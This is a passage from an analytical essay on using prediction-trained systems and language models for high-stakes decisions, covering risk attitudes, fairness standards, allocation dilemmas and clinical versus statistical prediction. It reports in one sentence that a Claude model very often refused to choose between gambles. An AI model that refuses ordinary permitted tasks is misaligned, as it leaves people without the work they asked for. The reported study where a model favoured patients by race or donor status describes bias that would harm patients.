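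They prove that if the right decision is always obvious, no number of observations can reveal the trade-off. Otherwise, the number needed is proportional to 1/(p × ε), where p is the density of cases around the person's threshold and ε is the precision required. If only one in 1,000 of a doctor's patients has a risk within a percentage point of that threshold, only about one in 1,000 of the doctor's decisions will help an observer locate it to within a percentage point.

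The theory allows for some imperfect decision-makers, such as a doctor who ignores part of the record, but it assumes that the observer knows the true probabilities. Otherwise, the observer can't tell whether a patient who refuses an operation fears death unusually strongly or thinks the operation is riskier than it is. Doctors' decisions also reveal the doctors' own trade-offs, which may differ from their patients'. And few people have made enough decisions of the kind that matter most; most claimants, for example, have never turned down a settlement.

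### Preferences nobody has worked out

The client may not have a settled preference for a system to learn. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use "judgment" to mean working out how good or bad each result of an action would be. They assume this takes time and thought.

In a small example of their model, a patient has one of two equally likely diseases. The standard treatment is worth 6 to the patient in either case. An operation is worth either 10 or 0 in each disease, depending on how the patient would feel about living with its effects. Until the patient thinks this through, the two values are equally likely.

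| What the patient knows | Expected value, before the cost of thinking |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 6 |
| The diagnosis | 6 |
| Their own preferences | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

In this example, even a perfect prediction of the disease is useless by itself, because the operation still looks worth 5 on average and the patient chooses the standard treatment. Knowing the patient's preferences alone helps only if the operation turns out to be worth 10 in both diseases, which has a probability of one in four. Knowing both lets the patient choose the operation whenever it suits the disease they have.

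Thinking a situation through in advance makes little sense if it seldom arises. If doing so costs 100 and avoids a mistake that costs 10,000, it is worthwhile only when the situation has more than a 1 per cent chance of occurring. Agrawal and colleagues cite the economist Jean Tirole, who argues that the parties to a contract leave out unlikely events for this reason. People therefore have few considered preferences about rare cases, for which labels are also scarce.

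Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines could handle both the most common situations, where people know what they want, and the rarest, where nobody knows and the machine has to use a default. Relying on a default is hard to accept when the stakes are high. Their model includes a safe action whose value is the same in every situation, but a patient with an unfamiliar and fast-moving disease may have no safe option. Their analysis also suggests a better approach, because once a prediction shows that a rare situation has occurred, its low prior probability is no longer a reason to avoid thinking about it.

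### How language models choose between gambles

Any advice a language model gives assumes some level of risk tolerance, even when the client has not stated one. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that models from different developers had different default risk profiles. Gemini's was moderately risky and very consistent, Llama's was more cautious, and GPT's was moderately aggressive and varied the most.

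Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured models' risk attitudes with certainty equivalents. In one experiment, they offered a model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens, and repeated each offer 50 times. A certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counts as neutral, because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens and a neutral model switches between 9 and 10. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly just calculate the mean, noting that early models were closer to neutral when they could reason before answering or saw all the options together.

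Other experiments varied who the tokens were for, and replaced the tokens with dollar gambles that paid 50 or 150 per cent of the mean. The last two columns of the table show how far the model's certainty equivalent fell below the mean.

| Model | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a person | Discount at a mean of $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0% | 8% |
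| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 5% | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | under 4% | under 4% |

With logarithmic utility and $50,000 in savings, the claimant in the settlement example would accept about 13 per cent less than the mean of the largest gamble and almost exactly the mean of the smallest. It is therefore reasonable to grow more cautious as the stakes rise. But Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were too cautious for this claimant at $10, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not cautious enough at $10 million.

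Extra caution on a person's behalf may also not match what that person wants. When each token was worth $10 to a human client, Opus 5 switched from the gamble to the sure amount at about $79. The claimant would want $99.90 to give up the same gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues report that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and very often refused to choose.

All these gambles had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test small chances of extreme results, which matter most for safety. They also acknowledge that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts for someone.

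### Whether advice follows a stated tolerance

In financial advice, models follow the client's stated risk tolerance closely. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, created 1,000 fictional clients and asked GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models to build each one a portfolio from 20 products. They fitted simpler statistical models to see which facts about a client predicted the recommendations. For most of the GPT models, self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 per cent of the predictive weight, and income for very little. The weight was more evenly spread for GPT-5.4, the largest of its family. US rules on investment advice require an adviser to consider a client's full circumstances, including age, income and when they will need the money.

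This reliance is a problem because people do not answer the question consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey in which households answered the same four-level question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. The second time, 41 per cent gave a different answer. The researchers gave seven models the details of 800 of these households twice, changing only the answer to the risk question. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating a prompt with the same risk answer moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

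The financial crisis of 2008 may have changed some people's real attitudes. But in a separate study that retested people after six months with no crisis in between, changes in their answers still moved the advice by 11 to 18 points on average.

How much should advice move when an answer changes? Let ρ be the correlation between a person's two answers and R² the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and similar facts predict. If the changes are all noise, the best estimate of the person's true attitude moves by

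λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

levels for each one-level change in the answer. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is 0.33. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this would justify. The estimate assumes that a model's response to an answer it has been told is very reliable shows how it would treat the client's true attitude. If the answers are more reliable than the survey suggests, the excess is smaller.

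Warning the models that the answer was unreliable reduced the swings but caused another problem. The models now advised clients who had refused to take any financial risk to put 22 per cent of their savings in stocks, up from 4 per cent, against the wishes of any who had meant their answer.

Medical advice seems to respond less. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases, a cancer patient and a patient with chest discomfort. Each case came with one of 12 statements of what the patient wanted, or none. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). They acknowledged the patient's values every time, but on average their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Statements about risk tolerance had one of the largest effects, about 1.2 points.

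When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 2.0, so the choice between these two models affected the advice more than a typical statement from the patient did. The pilot was small, with one run per condition, and nobody checked the ratings independently. It also cannot show how much the advice should have changed, because in some cases a patient's attitude to risk should make little difference to treatment.

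Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that models decided very consistently even on cases that sharply divided doctors. A patient who disagrees with one doctor's priorities can find another doctor with different ones, but if every clinic uses the same model, a second opinion will probably repeat the first. None of these studies asked a model to advise a claimant on a settlement, so it is unclear whether a model's legal advice would follow a client's stated risk tolerance closely, as its financial advice does, or only a little.

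### Judging decisions without an answer key

It is hard to say whether advice was good when there is no agreed right answer. Results are a poor guide, because a claimant who goes to trial against good advice may still win. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes to measure how closely a decision-maker's choices follow expected utility. The method assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

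exp(α × expected utility of the option).

An α of zero means choosing at random, and a very large α means almost always choosing the best option. For the claimant with logarithmic utility, the settlement's expected utility is 0.35 higher than the trial's. The claimant would settle 59 per cent of the time if α were 1 and 97 per cent of the time if α were 10. An analyst estimates α from many observed choices.

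Helzner tried this on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by now, with one set of choices about insurance claims and another about drawing balls from urns. Helzner tested whether α changed with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and detected a structured effect in two of the four combinations of model and task.

The method can detect erratic decisions where labels are lacking, which is useful for rare cases. But it measures consistency, so a model that always maximised the mean would score very well and still send the claimant to trial. Checking whose preferences the model's decisions reflected would require an estimate of its utilities. Helzner found that little could be learned about these from a realistic number of choices, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities explained the same choices almost equally well.

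### Asking the client

Defenders of prediction-trained systems can reply that the system doesn't need to infer any of this, because a client can state a preference. The financial studies partly support them, since a single answer has a large effect on the advice. But that answer is a general statement about willingness to take risks, which is a noisy measure and gives little information about how much the client can afford to lose.

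A specific question at the time of the decision works better. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 200 households, using scripted conversations in which the client's answer was one level away from an earlier answer. When the models advised immediately, the change moved the recommended share of stocks by 33.5 points. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the gap fell to 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the advice moved at least as far as it had without the question. The clients' replies were clear and the researchers supplied the question, so real conversations will go less smoothly.

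The claimant could answer a similar question without knowing about utility: would you rather have 110,000 for certain, or an even chance of 200,000 or 30,000? Asking avoids guessing at the client's tolerance, and the client has to think about a rare situation only once they are in it. The third premise is therefore a weak objection to a system that reports the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but a much stronger one to a system that reports only a mean or a recommendation.

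Asking the client does not always work. A patient may be unconscious, or an emergency may leave no time to ask. A client may also be unable to say how they would feel about living with a disability they have never had. Even a client who knows exactly what they want needs accurate odds to choose well. The claimant in the example should refuse the settlement if the true chance of winning is 70 per cent, but a model trained on only a handful of similar trials could easily estimate that chance at 50 per cent.

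## Fairness standards and contested values

Asking the client is a good remedy when the person who chooses also lives with the result. But many high-stakes decisions affect several people who want different things. A hospital that gives its last intensive-care bed to one patient withholds it from another, and a court that releases a defendant puts other people at some risk. Those affected may disagree about what is fair, and even about how to measure fairness.

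### Three fairness standards

A fairness standard is a stated rule for how errors or benefits may be distributed between groups or individuals. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) expresses the common standards for groups as equalities between probabilities. Suppose a system flags patients for urgent follow-up. Let A be a patient's group and S the system's predicted probability that the patient is ill. Let Y be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the system flags the patient and 0 if not.

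- Equal calibration means that a score has the same meaning in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and group a. For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is equal predictive value: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a), the share of flagged patients who are ill, is the same in every group.
- Equal error rates means that P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) and P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) are each the same in every group. The system then misses the same share of ill patients in each group and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones.
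- Equal selection rates means that P(D = 1 | A = a) is the same in every group, so the system flags the same share of each group however many of its members are ill.

These standards address different complaints. Without equal calibration, a score of 30 per cent would mean a higher risk in one group than in another. Without equal error rates, one group has a higher rate of missed illnesses or false alarms. Equal selection rates appeal to people who distrust the recorded outcomes, because this standard doesn't use them. The other two depend on labels, so a system can meet them for a proxy and still be unfair. The health-care algorithm was similarly unfair, even though it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients.

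### Why the standards conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the standards conflict, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that is ill. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of ill patients the system misses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients it flags. A share p × (1 − FNR) of the group is both ill and flagged, and for each of these patients there are on average (1 − PPV) / PPV healthy patients who are also flagged. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is healthy and flagged, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share that is healthy, gives the FPR.

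Suppose the positive predictive value is 0.8 and the false-negative rate is 0.25 in both groups, but half of group A and a fifth of group B are ill. The false-positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75 per cent in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 4.7 per cent in group B. A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B. The table shows what happens if the hospital changes its decisions for group B to match group A on other measures. Each group has 1,600 people.

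| Group | What it has in common with group A | Flagged | Flagged and ill | Predictive value | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 750 | 600 | 80% | 18.75% |
| B | Predictive value and miss rate | 300 | 240 | 80% | 4.7% |
| B | Both error rates | 480 | 240 | 50% | 18.75% |
| B | Selection rate | 750 | At most 320 | At most 43% | At least 34% |

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. In a group with base rate p, let a be the average score of the ill people and b the average score of the healthy ones. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals p, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to b = p(1 − a + b). If two groups have different base rates but the same a and b, the equation can hold for both only if b is 0 and a is 1, which means that every prediction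 is certain and correct.

Equal base rates and perfect prediction are therefore the two exceptions. Perfect prediction would still give unequal selection rates here, because it would flag half of group A and a fifth of group B. The conflict can also be too small to matter. If the base rates were 22 and 20 per cent, the false-positive rates would be 5.3 and 4.7 per cent.

Training a model to minimise log loss, without a fairness constraint, tends to make it about equally well calibrated across groups, at least for large groups that its inputs distinguish. A developer who does nothing about fairness will therefore usually get unequal error rates where base rates differ. Hiding each person's group from the model doesn't solve this, since other inputs, such as an address, often reveal it.

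A well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US courts, is partly about which fairness standard to use. As Kilbertus (2021) recounts in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, reporters at ProPublica called the tool biased because, among people who did not reoffend within two years, Black people had received worse scores than White people. This complaint is about unequal error rates, which equal calibration would not fix. If the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, any imperfect score that is calibrated in both groups will have unequal error rates.

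### Fair predictions and unfair decisions

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) rejects equal error rates as a standard for scores. It recommends calibration within each group and an equal ability to rank people within each group, which are compatible. But it points out that a score meeting both requirements can still produce a potentially unfair ranking.

Suppose a model gives half of group A a risk of 80 per cent and the other half a risk of 20 per cent. It gives 32 per cent of group B a risk of 50 per cent and the rest a risk of about 6 per cent. All these probabilities are right, so the base rates are again 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. The model ranks patients equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.80. A hospital that follows up everyone above 40 per cent will catch 80 per cent of the ill people in each group and wrongly flag 20 per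 cent of the healthy ones. If it is short of staff and raises the cut-off to 60 per cent, it will still catch 80 per cent of the ill people in group A but none in group B.

The model is the same in both cases. Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore argue that fairness is a property of the whole system, including the rule that turns predictions into decisions. In their view, the developer must supply sound predictions and the information needed to check fairness, which here would include each group's error rates at every cut-off. The decision-maker must choose a fairness standard and apply it.

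The hospital could keep the 60 per cent cut-off for group A and use 40 per cent for group B. It would then follow up a person in group B with a 50 per cent risk but not someone in group A with the same risk, which many people would call discrimination. Or it could accept the result on the grounds that its few places should go to those most likely to be ill. The hospital can calculate the effects of each choice, but it still has to decide between them.

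Error rates and selection rates also do not show why groups differ. Kilbertus shows that two different causal explanations can produce the same data but call for different verdicts on fairness. For example, patients from a distant district might have fewer referrals because many decline to travel, or because the referral form requires a document that they often lack. The hospital's figures could be identical in both cases. Judging fairness therefore requires finding out which explanation is true, and a mistake about the causes can make an unfair system look fair.

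### Small groups

An institution often cannot tell whether it has met its chosen standard. Suppose a model detects 800 of 1,000 ill patients in a large group and 16 of 20 in a small one. Both detection rates are 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 77 to 82 per cent for the large group and 56 to 94 per cent for the small one. The model might therefore be much worse for the small group, or noticeably better.

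The outcome of a fairness check may then depend on who has to prove what. If the hospital will use the model unless the data show a difference, a check on so few patients offers little protection. If the model detects only 60 per cent of ill patients in the small group, there is still about a 60 per cent chance that the interval from 20 patients will include 80 per cent. If the developer instead has to prove that the rates are within a few points of each other, even a perfectly fair model will fail.

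The hospital would need roughly 250 ill patients from the small group to reduce the margin to about 5 percentage points either way. If the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the group makes up 2 per cent of patients, that would require records from about 12 million people. The hospital could use data from larger groups by assuming that the model works similarly for everyone, but the check is supposed to test that assumption.

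Enforcing equality on such data can also do harm. Even if the model's true detection rate is 80 per cent for every group, it has about a one in five chance of catching 14 or fewer patients in a group with 20 ill patients. If a hospital responded by lowering that group's cut-off, it would cause extra false alarms to correct a difference that didn't exist.

### Questions that no outcome can settle

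Calibration and error rates measure how well predictions match outcomes, not whether the decisions based on them are fair. If two patients need the same kidney, the hospital will later learn how long the recipient lived, but that won't show which patient should have received it.

Another example is how to weigh length of life against quality of life. Suppose one treatment offers ten more years in severe pain and another offers six in good health. Health economists often multiply years by a quality weight between 0 and 1, where 1 is full health. If the weight for severe pain is 0.5, the ten years are worth five healthy years, so the second treatment is better. If it is 0.7, they are worth seven, so the first is better. The choice changes at 0.6, and survival data cannot be used to determine whether the right weight is above or below that.

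A patient choosing for themselves can decide how much weight to give years lived with a disability. When a health service applies one weight to everybody, that weight also affects who gets treated, because a low one weakens disabled people's claim to life-saving treatment. Scholars have written extensively about such questions in triage, the sorting of patients by priority, but *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that there is still no global consensus.

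A developer can still obtain labels by asking people what they would do or by collecting past decisions. The objection is that a model trained on these labels predicts judgements and does not justify them. If 68 of 100 people would give a kidney to a patient who never drank heavily over one who did, the model minimises error by naming the first patient every time. That answer reflects the majority's preference but doesn't establish that the drinker has a weaker claim, and the 32 people who disagreed have no effect on it. A model trained on past decisions will also repeat any prejudice behind them. More data would make the predictions more accurate without making the decisions better justified.

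This is the strongest form of the third premise, because adjusting decisions after training for how bad each kind of error is doesn't help when nobody agrees how bad each one is. The objection can go too far, though. Doctors also learn their values from other people, and wide agreement among people who have thought carefully about a question is some evidence about the answer. A public health service has good reason to care what the public thinks. These are reasons to give people's judgements some weight, but somebody still has to decide how much.

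The judgements can also be unstable. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* asked people about moving badly injured patients into intensive care. Participants answering in their first language rated this more moral than those answering in a second language did.

### Whose judgements language models match

In experiments on allocating treatment, language models often depart from majority opinion, although one might expect them to reproduce it after learning from so much human writing.

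In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations on scenarios where two patients need one kidney and one of them has a history of behaviour such as heavy drinking or smoking. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for people in an earlier study. Asked who should get the kidney, 67.6 per cent of people chose the other patient. Models that reasoned before answering made the same choice 9.4 per cent of the time, and models that did not reason first made it 24.7 per cent of the time. Most configurations nearly always left the choice to chance.

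The models also rated decisions based on behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that the majority is right. Their human data came mainly from educated people in Western countries, and many ethicists would agree with the models' ratings. The danger for a hospital is that if the model's judgements of responsibility match a doctor's, the doctor may expect its judgements about who should get the kidney to match too.

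Models behave differently when the patients differ in other ways. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' choices between pairs of patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose against the majority in 17 per cent of their answers, and the models did so in between 0.2 and 6 per cent. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. Most models matched people's choices when one patient was better placed on every count, but diverged when there was a trade-off. For example, people generally put age before drinking habits, and many models did the reverse. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the models in their own study chose randomly because the patients differed only in a characteristic that the models did not take into account.

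A model can also give weight to facts that are supposed to be irrelevant. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked a GPT-5 model to choose between two patients in 30,618 comparisons, telling it that their clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit were identical. The estimates below are adjusted for the order in which the patients appeared, and 50 per cent would mean that a characteristic made no difference.

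| Patient | Compared with | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Major donor to the hospital | Non-donor | 32.0% |
| High-status professional | Hourly service worker | 30.5% |

The order of the patients also had a large effect, with the model choosing the first one in 76.6 per cent of comparisons. Because it had to pick someone, even a slight preference could have decided each case, so the results don't show that race would outweigh a real difference in need. But the model also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100, and although it could have scored them equally, Indigenous patients scored about 17 points higher than White ones. Some people would defend giving priority to disadvantaged groups, but a hospital using the model would be following such a policy without having adopted it, and perhaps without knowing about it.

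Models' agreement with doctors is also limited on more routine questions. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven models' urgency ratings with doctors' for 39,375 emergency patients. Some models agreed moderately with the doctors, but none agreed closely enough for the study to recommend using it without supervision.

### Predicting the range of opinion

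Defenders of prediction-trained systems have several replies to the charge that prediction is not justification, and a case with almost no precedents is a good test of those replies. Suppose a gene therapy trial has one place left and two children with the same rare disease qualify. One is a baby without symptoms, who would probably gain more from the treatment. The other is a five-year-old who can no longer walk and was diagnosed late because the family lived far from a specialist.

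Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, distinguish four ideas of justice that lead to different choices between an older child and a baby. Giving priority to the greatest need and correcting for unequal access to care both favour the older child. Maximising total benefit favours the baby, and equal distribution suggests drawing lots.

One reply is that a system should predict the whole range of judgements instead of only the most common one. If doctors split 55 to 45, it should report that split, so that the minority view is included. The consistent answers that models gave in the study by Chandak and colleagues suggest that current models don't do this by themselves. The typical dilemma in the study divided 25 doctors about 18 to 7. Each of 12 models answered all 50 dilemmas ten times, and its answers varied no more on the cases that divided doctors than on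 the others. The average correlation between the doctors' disagreement and the variation in a model's answers was −0.005.

Training on human decisions can help models predict people's choices to some extent. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 kidney allocation decisions by 132 people, some of whom could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. The best model's accuracy in predicting further choices between two patients rose from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree's. The models also began to choose the coin, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

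Those cases involved only three facts about each patient, and the models had thousands of similar decisions to learn from. For the two children, a hospital might be able to ask five specialists. If they split three to two, the 95 per cent interval for the share of all such specialists who would agree with the majority runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. Even if the hospital knew that exactly 60 per cent of them favoured the baby, it would still have to decide whether to give the baby the place or hold a lottery weighted 60 to 40.

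More modestly, the system could set out the reasonable answers and the case for each, without using numbers. Chandak and colleagues found that models often acknowledged values on both sides before making a recommendation. For a dilemma without precedents, the list of considerations may be more useful than the recommendation.

### Letting the client choose

Another reply is that the system should take its values from the client. This has an advantage in rare cases because it doesn't depend on precedents. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested how well it works in emergency triage. They asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and separately for a recommendation. They then worked out how many unnecessary referrals each model's two answers implied were as bad as one missed emergency.

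Without instructions, this ratio varied considerably between models and, within the same model, with the amount of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues then specified target ratios from 0.1 to 100 and tested 1,248 versions of the cases. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the instruction closely over most of the range. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when their reasoning was turned off or kept to a minimum.

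A ratio of 100 means referring anyone with a risk above about 1 per cent. A weak response to such a high ratio therefore matters most to clients who fear a rare disaster, although stating a preference clearly still helps.

This reply fails in the gene therapy trial, where each family would choose its own child. Following the client's wishes gives no answer until someone decides who the client is, and that decision can affect the advice. Zhao and colleagues gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about rare diseases and found that all of them favoured justice over the patient's welfare or wishes, usually interpreting justice as equal distribution rather than distribution by need. The models leaned towards justice when the scenario named a committee as the decision-maker, but shifted towards the patient's welfare and wishes when a medical team or an individual was in charge.

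Some of that shift is defensible, because a committee is responsible for other patients and an individual is entitled to choose their own care. The shift also qualifies the main result, since a committee was in charge in about 60 per cent of the scenarios. But a hospital could get a different recommendation about the same two children by changing one line of the description.

### Settling the standard in public

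The remaining reply is that a public body should choose the standard through a procedure that people can examine and challenge. The system would then predict only facts, such as survival, and apply that standard. People who dislike the standard would at least know who chose it and how to object.

Federal policy requires US homelessness services to consider how vulnerable a household is, and communities adopt questionnaires that turn a household's answers into a score. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used real questionnaires from St. Louis to test whether language models would rank households similarly. The models' rankings had correlations of between −0.20 and 0.22 with the official ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. Rankings from two runs of the same model on the same households had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.48.

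The researchers used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so that they could keep the confidential records on their own computers. Larger models may be steadier. The official scores are also an imperfect benchmark. Critics say the main questionnaire is biased, and the scores hardly predicted which families and young people caseworkers housed. A public procedure can therefore produce a poor rule, and staff may not follow it.

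If an institution does use a model to rank people, it should check consistency in two ways. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count circular choices, in which a model puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A. Their measure is

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number).

Among 30 households there are 4,060 triples, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. If a tenth of all triples are circular, ζ is 0.64. The other check is whether a second run produces the same ranking. Across three housing datasets and one of emergency patients, Llama had the fewest circular choices but was never the most stable between runs. Qwen was the most stable in all four but had the most circular choices in three. Where choices are circular, a household's place in the queue depends partly on how the program happens to resolve the contradiction. Neither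 check can detect a model that is consistently biased.

A questionnaire written in advance will probably have no rule for the two children either. But a public procedure can assign cases its rules don't cover to a person or committee, require them to give reasons, and allow an appeal if there is time. The decision about these children would become a precedent that others could criticise. A prediction-trained system has no comparable way to make a decision legitimate, although it could help whoever decides by estimating how much each child would gain. For a disease this rare, those estimates might be based on a handful of earlier patients.

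## People and machines on rare cases

A model might base its estimates for the two children in the gene therapy trial on a handful of earlier patients, but so might a specialist. Whether to rely on the model depends on whether anyone else would do better on the same case. An old argument is that people do better than models on rare cases.

### The broken-leg argument

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the argument to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Suppose a table of past behaviour shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An observer who knows about the leg will put the chance that he goes near zero, while the table still gives 90 per cent.

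The example supports letting people overrule formulas. A formula uses a fixed set of inputs, and no set covers everything that might matter. Each omitted fact is rare, so past data would be little help in estimating its effect even if someone had recorded it, but there are many such facts. People can often work out what an unfamiliar fact implies because they understand the situation. They don't need records of other professors with broken legs to know that this one will probably stay at home.

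Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such exceptions, but wanted to know how often they were right. In 1,000 Fridays, the table's forecast of a visit is right 900 times. If broken legs explain 20 of the 100 absences, an observer who overrules the table only on those 20 Fridays will be right 920 times. If the observer also overrules it on 100 other Fridays because the professor looks tired, and tiredness doesn't affect whether he goes, about 92 of those overrides will be wrong and the observer's total will fall to about 836. Just 24 such overrides would cancel the benefit of noticing every broken leg.

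This calculation gives every error the same weight. If the table were a rule for sending patients home, the same 120 overrides would prevent 28 missed emergencies and cause 92 unnecessary admissions. The overrides would do more good than harm if a missed emergency were more than about 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary admission.

### A century of formulas against experts

The earliest comparison that Recht describes dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and added up the scores. Two prison psychiatrists also judged who would violate parole. When predicting that a man would not violate parole, the first psychiatrist was right 85 per cent of the time, the second 80 per cent and the formula 86 per cent. When predicting that he would,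 they were right 30, 51 and 51 per cent of the time, respectively. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula gave a prediction for everyone.

Later comparisons mostly gave similar results. Recht summarises a 2000 review of 136 predictions by Grove and colleagues. Formulas were more accurate than clinicians by at least about five percentage points in 46 per cent of them, and clinicians were more accurate by that much in fewer than 6 per cent. The rest were close. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 52 per cent favoured statistical methods and 10 per cent favoured clinicians.

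### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the way researchers set up these contests makes the result almost inevitable. Both sides receive the same recorded facts, x, about each person. The outcome has only a few possible values, and the score is an average over everyone. Let n(x) be the number of people with the facts x, out of N in total, and q(x) the share of them who have the outcome. If S(p, y) is the score for predicting p when the outcome is y, the average score is the sum, over every combination of facts, of

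[n(x) / N] × [q(x) × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) × S(p(x), 0)].

The best prediction for each group therefore depends only on q(x), and with the Brier loss it equals q(x). If 30 of 100 patients with identical records fall ill, predicting 30 per cent for all of them gives an average loss of 0.21. A clinician who predicts 20 per cent for half of them and 40 per cent for the rest, based on hunches that carry no information, has an average loss of 0.22. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best method.

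This advantage depends on having enough past cases to estimate q(x). With thousands of similar patients the estimate will be good, but with one it will be either 0 or 100 per cent, and with none no estimate is possible. Recht accepts that if new outcomes are completely unlike past ones, the clinician and the actuary are both stuck.

The weight n(x)/N also means that rare groups barely affect the average. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are rare. A formula is right on 90 per cent of common cases and 40 per cent of rare ones, while a clinician is right on 84 per cent and 80 per cent. Overall, the formula is right on 89.5 per cent of cases and the clinician on 84.0 per cent. Grove and colleagues would count the formula as clearly better, although the clinician is twice as accurate on the rare cases. The many studies in which formulas beat clinicians are therefore weak evidence about which does better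 on rare cases.

Recht describes other limits. Meehl made his claim only for questions with a few possible answers, and thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones. Formulas also go out of date as populations change, and medical risk scores may lose their effectiveness within years but stay unchanged for decades. Patients care more about their own results than about the average, and a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out.

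The dispute over whether averages apply to individuals at all is older. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected that a delinquent does not have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending merely because 80 per cent of similar delinquents do. He argued that if we knew all the causes in the delinquent's case, we could predict with certainty. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to this kind of objection ten years later that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from earlier patients either. His answer works well against a specialist who relies on three similar cases. It has less force against the observer of the broken leg, who reasons from how people walk rather than from a count of earlier professors.

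### Do overrides help in practice?

Meehl proposed keeping a record of how often clinicians are right when they say that a case is different. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) did something similar for bail judges, using a method that allows for the selective labels problem. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They also found that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

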